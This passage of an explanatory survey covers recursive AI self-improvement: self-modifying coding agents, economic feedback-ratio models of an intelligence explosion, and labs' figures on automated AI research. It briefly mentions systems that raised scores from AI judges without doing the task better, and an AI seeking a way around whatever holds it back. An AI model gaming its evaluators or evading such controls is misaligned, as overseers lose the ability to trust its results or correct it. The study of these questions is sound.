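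The distinction also becomes less clear when a task has many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and training raises this to 95%. On a single step, that is only sharpening, since the old model would almost certainly succeed within a few tries. But on a task with 50 steps that must all be right, the old model would succeed about once in 70,000 attempts and the new one about once in 13. If each attempt takes an hour, the old model would take about eight years on average to succeed, and the new one about 13 hours.

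## Agents that rewrite their own code

A system built on a language model can also improve without changing the model's weights. Its scaffold is an ordinary program, so a model that can write programs can edit it, then use the new scaffold to make the next edit. The new version might ask the model for five answers instead of one, or give it a better tool for changing files. A benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, shows whether the edit helped. People wrote the problems and the tests that check the answers, so these systems have outside help in judging their changes, much like the models that trained with an answer key.

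### STOP

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, provide the clearest early evidence of a starting threshold for such systems. They wrote a short program called an improver. It takes any program, together with a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code:

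1. The improver asks the model for better versions of the improver.
2. Each version tries to improve a program for some practical task, and its score is how well the resulting programs do.
3. The version with the highest score becomes the new improver, and the process repeats.

The practical task was a puzzle called parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten 0s and 1s, labeled by whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Some of the labels are wrong. The program has to predict the correct labels for new strings, and guessing gets half of them right.

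With GPT-4, the original improver produced programs that were right 61% of the time, and the average rose over the next three rounds of self-improvement. With GPT-3.5, the original improver started slightly higher, at 65%, but accuracy then fell, as it also did with Mistral's Mixtral model. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more.

All three models began with the same improver and the same task, so the difference came from the models. GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible strategies, such as imitating natural selection, but wrote faulty code to carry them out. One strategy randomly replaced bits of text in a program, with a small chance of a change on each line. A short program could still work after this, but the improver's own code was longer and so was damaged more. When most changes did harm, a version that accidentally returned every program unchanged could score highest. Such an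 improver also returns its own code unchanged, so progress stops.

The starting score was a poor guide to which model could improve. GPT-4 began behind mainly because it tried more ambitious solutions, such as training a small neural network, and ran out of time. Three models and one task are too few to locate the threshold, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that a weaker model might succeed with a better starting scaffold or a larger budget.

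### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps only its latest improver, so after a bad round the next one starts from a worse improver. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of every version that still works. It relies on tests rather than the proof that the original Gödel machine needs.

Each version is a coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The starting agent was deliberately simple. It had one tool for running commands and another that could view or replace a file only as a whole. Each round then went as follows:

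1. The system chose a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the records of the parent's attempts at the benchmark and suggested a new feature.
3. The parent added the feature to its own code, which produced a child.
4. The child tried ten coding problems. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive and went on to more problems.

The choice of parent was random but weighted. An agent that solved a share a of its problems and already had n working children got the weight

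w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The rule for choosing the next parent favors good agents, but also ones that the search has hardly explored. An agent that solves 50% of its problems and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the second is slightly more likely to be chosen.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample from SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. SWE-bench tests agents on fixing real problems in open-source Python projects. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The winning agent scored higher, 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot problems used in the search. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so the whole-benchmark score is the better guide.

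Many of the changes were practical. The agent learned to view a file by line and replace a single piece of text. It also made several attempts at each problem and had a model choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table gives the best agents' scores, and the Polyglot scores come from the 50-problem sample.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
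|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so nearly two-thirds of the full system's gain did not require an improving editor. The other 11 points are evidence that improved agents were better at making further improvements. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 10-point difference on that benchmark is probably not just luck.

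### Why it helps to keep worse versions

The archive made an even bigger difference than self-modification. Without it, the system gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot.

In the accept–reject model, each bad change that a system accepts undoes a good one. An archive prevents most of this damage, because the parent is still available if the child is worse. Nearly half of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could no longer edit code properly, but the system lost only the time it took to make and test each one. A system with an archive can therefore improve even when bad changes greatly outnumber good ones, as long as it can keep trying until it produces a good one and can identify it by testing. This should lower the starting threshold.

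An archive also lets the search get past dead ends. Someone who types quickly with two fingers will be slower for a few weeks after switching to all ten, and she would never learn to touch-type if she went back to whichever method was faster each day. A search that kept only the best-scoring agent could get stuck in the same way if a new tool helped only after later edits enabled the agent to use it. Among the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, the score twice fell below the parent's, in rounds 4 and 56, but later descendants outperformed every agent before them.

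A version that always built on the best agent so far would usually have abandoned such a line, and it reached only 39.7%. But this simpler rule can still produce large gains. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that a similar system from 2025, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, rose from 17% to 53% on another sample of SWE-bench problems.

### Better choices of parent and better evidence

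An agent's own score is a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be. Wenyi Wang and colleagues therefore designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), which judges a possible parent by adding up its successes and failures and those of all its descendants (Liu, Liu and colleagues, *Mendel Gödel Machine*, 2026).

Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 problems, but its two children solve 3 of 10 each. Agent B solves 5 of 10, and its children solve 6 and 7. A has the better score, but its family has solved 12 of 30 problems and B's has solved 18 of 30, so the system will usually choose B. The choice is partly random, and more so when the system has little evidence, which gives new agents a chance.

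*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Wang and colleagues' theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true potential of each family could do what the original Gödel machine does. A real system can only estimate that potential from the descendants it has already tested. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench problems, but it used a different language model from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so their scores do not show which search method is better.

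The Mendel Gödel Machine changes the evidence that an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at one problem, and that attempt might have failed by chance. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show the agent its attempts at several problems, or another agent's attempt at the same problem. Liu and colleagues compared it with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, and gave each system 200 tests and 24 edits. On 60 SWE-bench problems, the starting agent scored 68.3%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine 78.3%, so each step is a difference of only three problems. The differences on Polyglot were much larger, with scores of 50.8%, 77.9% and 93.2% in the same order. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary.

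Darzi and colleagues repeated each of their experiments 12 times and scored the final agents on problems that the search had not used. They compared the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing parents with a new method that predicts how good an edit will be before testing it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Polyglot score rose from 57.4% to 64.0% with the older method and 65.2% with the new one. With GPT-4o, it rose from 22.0% to 25.7% with the older method and 28.4% with the new one. These gains are real but much smaller than the headline figures from other systems, partly because the scaffold was very simple and the searches were short.

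### Editing the improver and the judge

People designed the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and its rule for choosing parents, and the agents could not change either. The system also relies on its task being coding, because getting better at other tasks would not make an agent better at editing itself.

*Hyperagents* (2026) combines two agents in one program. One does the task, and the other edits the whole program, including its own code. The improvement procedure can therefore improve even when the task has nothing to do with code. However, a bad edit to the procedure can affect every later edit, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such systems are harder to keep from degenerating as they become more open-ended. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its tools during a task instead of between rounds of testing.

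The tests can also change. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), agents that judge work evolve alongside the agents that do it. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

The system divides the search into periods and uses one judge throughout each period so that the scores within it are comparable. Meanwhile, it tests new judges on examples with known answers, such as code changes that people accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, the best judge takes over, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old one.

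On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, ordinary tests still checked whether the code worked, and an evolving reviewer also evaluated it. Iacob and colleagues ran the search with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, set to do little reasoning before answering. The best agent solved 82.1% of new problems, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed judge. The two searches were about level for a while, but then the one with the fixed judge stopped improving.

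The evolving judge let the system work on tasks that have no ready-made test, though people still supplied the examples used to choose the best judge. The share of scientific papers that a panel of AI reviewers accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. Human experts might not agree with the panel, and some variants in experiments of this kind have raised their score without doing the task any better.

### Whether the gains carry over

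The scaffold of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent transferred well to other models and another benchmark, which suggests that it did more than exploit the quirks of the ones it had evolved with. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of its original model, the agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that had evolved on that benchmark.

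The Polyglot agent transferred less well. It had evolved using o3-mini to solve the problems, and with two Claude models it beat the starting agent by only about one point. On SWE-bench, it scored 24.5%, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

Results for later systems are also mixed. Liu and colleagues took scaffolds evolved with Qwen on SWE-bench and used them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The score rose from 45.0% to 70.0% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold and to 75.0% with the Mendel Gödel Machine's. But a scaffold that the Huxley-Gödel Machine evolved on Polyglot lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, from 16.7% to 13.3%, while the Mendel Gödel Machine's scaffold raised it to 26.7%.

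A likely explanation is that some edits fix general weaknesses and others suit a particular kind of problem. Almost any model benefits from being able to change one line without rewriting the whole file, but advice on approaching short exercises may be useless, or even distracting, in a large project.

### The limit set by the model

A scaffold can greatly improve a model's results, but it is limited by what the model can do. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and a test can recognize a correct solution, a scaffold that allows ten attempts will solve the problem about 89% of the time. If the model never solves it, ten thousand attempts won't help, though the scaffold might still succeed by dividing the problem into easier steps or giving the model a better tool.

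Changing the model can raise an agent's benchmark score more than many rounds of self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine took 80 rounds to reach 30.7% on Polyglot with o3-mini, while its starting agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In experiments by Darzi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began 35 points ahead of GPT-4o on Polyglot, and no search raised either model's average by more than 8 points.

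The Mendel Gödel Machine is the best evidence on the other side, since its scaffold added more than 40 points to a small model's score on Polyglot. How much a scaffold can add depends on the model and on how much of the model's ability the original scaffold wasted. A search's gains can also level off because its score is approaching 100%, which leaves little room for improvement on that benchmark.

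The results with GPT-6 Astra suggest that a scaffold helps less when the model reasons for longer. The table shows the share of new DeepSWE problems that the model solved with a standard scaffold and with scaffolds from the two searches, both of which used low reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Search with fixed judge | Red Queen search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
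| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The Red Queen scaffold added 13.3 points at low effort but only 2.7 at high effort, where the scaffold from the other search did slightly worse than the standard one. The scaffolds may partly have made up for reasoning the model could do by itself with more time.

Zhang and colleagues do not know whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving in a longer run. They recognize that the underlying model limits it, and suggest that future versions could rewrite their own training programs to produce a new model. This would remove the limit in principle, but each round would take far more computing.

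### Better at coding or better at improving

The most direct way to test whether an agent has become better at making improvements is to give an early version and a late version the same programs to improve. STOP comes close, because it scores an improver by how much it improves other programs. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers that GPT-4 had produced after four rounds and tried it on five new tasks. It beat the original improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on another task. The improver had become better at improving short programs, though this does not show that it was better at improving its own, longer code.

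The evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine is less direct. Letting improved agents make the edits produced better descendants than having the starting agent make them all. It also left about 51% of agents still able to edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. But the share was also 32.5% when agents edited themselves without an archive of earlier agents, so self-modification alone did not make agents more likely to keep that ability.

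The improvement was also limited to one part of the work. The agents became better at carrying out changes, but o1 suggested what to change and stayed the same throughout, so the suggestions may not have improved. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they had, and they see no fundamental reason why the agent could not suggest the changes itself.

In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues class nearly all current systems as weakly self-improving and say that none in use has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. That is fair if the improvement has to keep going. If it does not, the Darwin Gödel Machine probably counts as recursive self-improvement, though its model and search procedure are fixed and people built its benchmark.

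## When gains from self-improvement outpace rising difficulty

Once a system has passed the starting threshold, each improvement makes the system better at finding more, but also uses up one of the easier improvements, so those that remain are harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

Like Turing, Yudkowsky compares the process with a nuclear pile, but he focuses on the numbers. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first pile able to sustain a chain reaction. Its multiplication factor, k, was only 1.0006, so each neutron led to slightly more than one neutron in the next generation. The neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. In a nuclear explosion, k might be about 2.3.

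Yudkowsky asks what k would be for intelligence, meaning how much more intelligence a system finds when it uses a gain in intelligence to look for more. He calls this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment." If k is below 1, the process fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, the process might resemble the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvested their discoveries. If k is well above 1, the result would be an explosion. Yudkowsky supports this last possibility by again pointing out that people cannot rebuild their brains the way an AI could.

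He acknowledges that the comparison with a nuclear pile has limits. Unlike uranium held in check by control rods, an AI might look for a way around whatever is holding it back. Another difference works against the AI, because it can make each discovery only once, whereas a pile has so many uranium atoms that the first million fissions hardly affect the next million.

### The economists' condition

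Economists have a standard way to describe discoveries that get harder to find, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research an AI can do with a given amount of computing. Then

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where dA/dt is the rate at which A improves, L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1. It allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β is positive and represents the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With a fixed number of human researchers, A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.

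Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of AI labor is the available computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C · A. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If computing stays fixed, growth speeds up when λ is greater than β and slows down when λ is smaller. The feedback ratio is therefore λ/β, which is how much a gain raises research output divided by how much harder it makes the next gain.

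Suppose λ − β is 0.1. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes 93% as long as the last. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take about 7.5 years. If λ − β is instead −0.1, each doubling takes 107% as long as the last, and ten take about 14 years.

Improvement continues in the second case, although the eleventh doubling takes twice as long as the first. A ratio of 1 separates speeding up from slowing down, and a system below it can still improve a great deal. This threshold is more demanding than k = 1 in a pile, where a constant k above 1 produces only exponential growth. A ratio above 1 produces faster-than-exponential growth, which in this model eventually leads to a vertical asymptote.

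Papers on this subject use r for two quantities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while others use it for the ratio λ/β. Both have a threshold of 1, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.5.

Ord also notes that because A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of *labor* rather than intelligence. It treats a more efficient AI as more researchers of the same ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that by the same reasoning, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord regards the equation as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

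### Burtsev's ratio

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to a whole research organization, which may include people. His ratio is

χa/σ

The first term, a, is how much a gain in AI capability would raise research productivity if the organization could make full use of it. The second, χ, is the fraction of that benefit that remains after checking, testing and training a successor. The third, σ, is how much the gain increases the difficulty of further progress.

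Suppose a better model could make research 10% more productive, but half the benefit is lost because people cannot check its work fast enough, leaving a 5% gain. If the improvement in the model also makes further progress 4% harder, the ratio of productivity gain to added difficulty is 1.25. If only a third of the benefit survives, the ratio falls to about 0.83, even though the model is just as capable.

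The formula agrees with the economists' condition in the simple case where capability is the logarithm of A. A small gain then raises research output in proportion to λ and difficulty in proportion to β, so χa equals λ, σ equals β, and the ratio is λ/β. Burtsev also includes a delay before an improvement benefits research, but the delay affects only how quickly progress speeds up, not whether the ratio is above 1.

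Better evidence of a ratio above 1 is that each gain in capability contributes more to the next. Fast progress is not evidence of this. A laboratory that doubles its budget might improve its models twice as fast, but it also uses up easy ideas twice as fast, so in Burtsev's basic model the ratio stays the same. A ratio that has just passed 1 may also be hard to recognize, because with real data it would be difficult to tell a doubling that took 93% as long as the last from one that took 107% as long.

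The ratio may not stay above 1. Burtsev supposes that any one approach to AI has a limit, and that progress gets harder as researchers approach it. In one of his scenarios, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit. The ratio starts at 0.75 and rises as the organization makes better use of its AI. By his equations, it is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, and it never exceeds 1.06. A new approach could raise the limit and start another period with the ratio above 1.

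Even this weak feedback cuts the time for capability to reach 0.8 from 96 years to about 25. In another scenario, where the ratio never reaches 1, the time still falls to 74 years. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to forecast, but they show that feedback can matter on either side of the threshold.

Progress can also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect temporary "growth spurts" because AI will probably be better at some parts of model training than others.

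### Whether the threshold is a level of capability

Several laboratories can exceed the threshold together when none of them does so alone. Suppose that two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7, and that each also gets 0.4 units of improvement from every unit the other gains. If both improve by one unit, each then gets 0.7 units from its own gain and 0.4 from the other's, for a total of 1.1, which is above the threshold. If they stopped sharing their results, both would fall back to 0.7.

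Whether a system can sustain its own acceleration therefore depends on what is counted as part of it. Transfers between laboratories also help only if they contain discoveries the receiving laboratory has not already made.

Burtsev concludes that the threshold is a property of the research loop and need not fall at any particular level of capability. The examples partly support this, because the same model can be part of a loop with a ratio of 1.25 in one organization and 0.83 in another. A rule such as "the explosion begins at human level" therefore cannot hold for every organization.

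But capability still affects the ratio. STOP, for example, improved with GPT-4 but got worse with GPT-3.5. A model that cannot do useful research has an a of about zero, and better management will not help. In Burtsev's scenario, χ rises with capability, so the ratio passes 1 at a definite point, about 0.11. When he doubles a, the ratio starts at 1.5, already above the threshold. So a particular loop can have a threshold level of capability, but no single level applies to every loop.

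### Estimates of the ratio

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but researchers can estimate their ratio from past progress. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of research effort. For example, if a field's research effort doubled four times while its software's efficiency doubled five times, the ratio would be 1.25.

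Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied this idea to computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared progress in several fields with the growth of research effort. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made another estimate that year, and so did Ho and Parker Whitfill. Tadepalli collected these results and added his own, based mainly on how quickly the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen.

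| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

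Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range is entirely above it. The data are too uncertain to show whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07. But the efficiency estimates in his sources range from a gain of about 9% a year to 3.2-fold. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that help models of every size equally, and leaves out those that help large models most.

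The other number in Tadepalli's ratio is also doubtful, because it counts only staff, and laboratories have also bought far more computers for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that all research inputs together grow roughly threefold a year. With that figure, the ratio would be about 0.84.

A high ratio is not enough if AI can do only some of the work. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and progress on one cannot fully make up for a lack of progress on another. Under his preferred estimate of how well tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labor on half the tasks would multiply research output by at most about 6, and on 90% of the tasks by at most about 370. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the limits would be only 2 and 10.

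Acceleration therefore continues only if AI becomes more efficient fast enough and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough. Efficiency gains alone leave people as the bottleneck, and automating more tasks without those gains spreads the same computing power more thinly.

Tadepalli estimates the second condition from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. He gets 3.45, well above the required 1. The estimate assumes that tasks become harder for AI only as they get longer, which is doubtful for work such as choosing a research direction. When he varied all his inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

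### The argument from diminishing returns

Some people doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible, because ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that this has happened in many industries. For example, continuing to double the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

But diminishing returns do not by themselves mean that the feedback ratio is below 1. Over those four decades or so, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times, a ratio of about 5. Each doubling of density was harder than the last, but if each had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have sped up greatly. The argument from diminishing returns holds only if difficulty rises faster than research output, and in chips it rose more slowly.

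The same point applies to the "intelligence fizzle", in which w units of effort yield an improvement of only log(w). Whether progress fizzles out depends on how much each improvement raises research productivity. Suppose each new point on a test takes twice as much research as the last. If each point makes research 10% more productive, progress slows down. If each point makes research three times as productive, progress speeds up, although the test score still rises only with the logarithm of effort.

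A METR experiment from July 2026, described by Cunningham and colleagues, provides some more direct evidence of diminishing returns in AI research. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People could still find improvements, for roughly $2,500 in labor per 1% of extra speed.

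This is a problem for anyone who expects many present-day agents to replace human researchers. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because the experiment gave more money to the same agents, and a better agent might find improvements that these missed. The agents' results also came from a single run.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

Computing limits how many AI researchers can work at once, and they also need it for experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If testing each new idea occupies a thousand computers for a week, having ten times as many researchers will mostly mean that ideas wait longer to be tested.

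How serious this is depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out in 2025 by comparing how laboratories divided their spending between staff and computing as prices changed. Their results were consistent both with researchers being a good substitute for experiments and with researchers being no substitute at all.

Better algorithms could reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed number of computers could run more experiments. More capable researchers might also choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. But the algorithms may be useful only with more computing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past progress in algorithms helped large models more than small ones.

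Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing available for training. If T is 100, better algorithms raise capability until A is also 100, and capability is then 10,000. After that, even a perfect algorithm adds nothing unless T rises. An AI that improved only its algorithms would get stuck.

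They also suggest a reason why this might not happen. Laboratories have had more computing power every year, so they have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, an AI could look for algorithms that make better use of what is available, as university researchers with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how much an AI would find this way.

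AI could also help provide more computing power. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three kinds of feedback could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It gives about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgments rather than measurements. The two chip-related kinds of feedback have better odds, but they also depend on outside factories.

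*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such feedback loops in one model. Research in one field helps research in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity, or unlimited growth in a finite time, within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this if automation advanced fast enough. But the simulation assumed that software research was already fully automated, so it does not show that AI can reach that point by itself.

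### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Most estimates of λ/β have the same limitation, because they describe what would happen if AI did all the research. While people still do much of it, a gain in AI efficiency raises total research output by less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore try to measure the feedback as it is today. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

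Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The return to research is the same quantity as λ/β. They take it to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year.

One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Historically, the score rose by about 6.5 points whenever the computing used for training grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. The analysis assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing. One point on the index then has to raise effective research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%, for the product to reach 1.

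Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

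The calculation probably overstates the effect in two ways. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and even a true fourfold gain for engineers would not make research as a whole four times as productive, since research also depends on computing power. The two figures also aren't quite comparable, because the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

But 9% is an average, and the effect may have grown along the way. If the first 8 points had made no difference and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those last points would have been worth about 19%, above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the same calculation gives 9%, below the threshold.

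The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention Ho's estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If so, the return to research would be about 2.1, and each point on the index would need to raise research effort by only about 7%. Their own figure is 9%, so using Ho's estimate would reverse their conclusion, though it is reasonable on the numbers they chose.

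## How far AI research now runs without people

The estimates of today's feedback rely heavily on what AI laboratories disclose about themselves, and since mid-2026 the laboratories have disclosed much more about how they use AI in their own research. A whole laboratory, including its staff, already improves itself, but it is less clear how much of that improvement would continue without the staff.

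### The laboratories' own figures

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The 80% figure is the share of lines of finished code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Some of the remaining lines come from programs that generate code automatically, rather than from people. The company's leaders have estimated Claude's share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

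The figure is a poor measure of who did the thinking. If an engineer spends a morning working out what a program should do, and Claude then writes all thousand lines of it, the whole program counts as Claude's.

Anthropic's newer measure covers all of its AI research and development. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general request while people only supervise.

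*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task. Claude investigated how staff did each kind, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI had done. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none was fully autonomous.

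Anthropic reported both figures about itself, and its own models made the ratings behind the 26%. Rating error alone probably doesn't explain an increase from under 1% to 26%, but the increase may overstate how much changed in six months. If Claude was already doing nearly enough of many tasks to count as leading them, a modest improvement could have made all of them count at once.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

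Agents also need a good deal of supervision. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Counting failures, the share of these tasks that agents completed alone was even smaller. For example, if they succeeded at 70% of the tasks and needed help with half of those, they completed only 35% alone.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the researchers worked. But an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to this figure as one that spends eight hours solving the problem.

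### Well-defined tasks and open questions

AI has improved fastest at research tasks where someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

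The 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. It doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast, and the company warns against reading it as a real-world speed-up. The models can still be compared because they all had the same task, and the comparison shows a very large improvement in less than a year.

Agents have also done well on a less structured problem. Anthropic asked them to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

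The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents could also use a clear score to see which ideas were working, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine could with its benchmark. The result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

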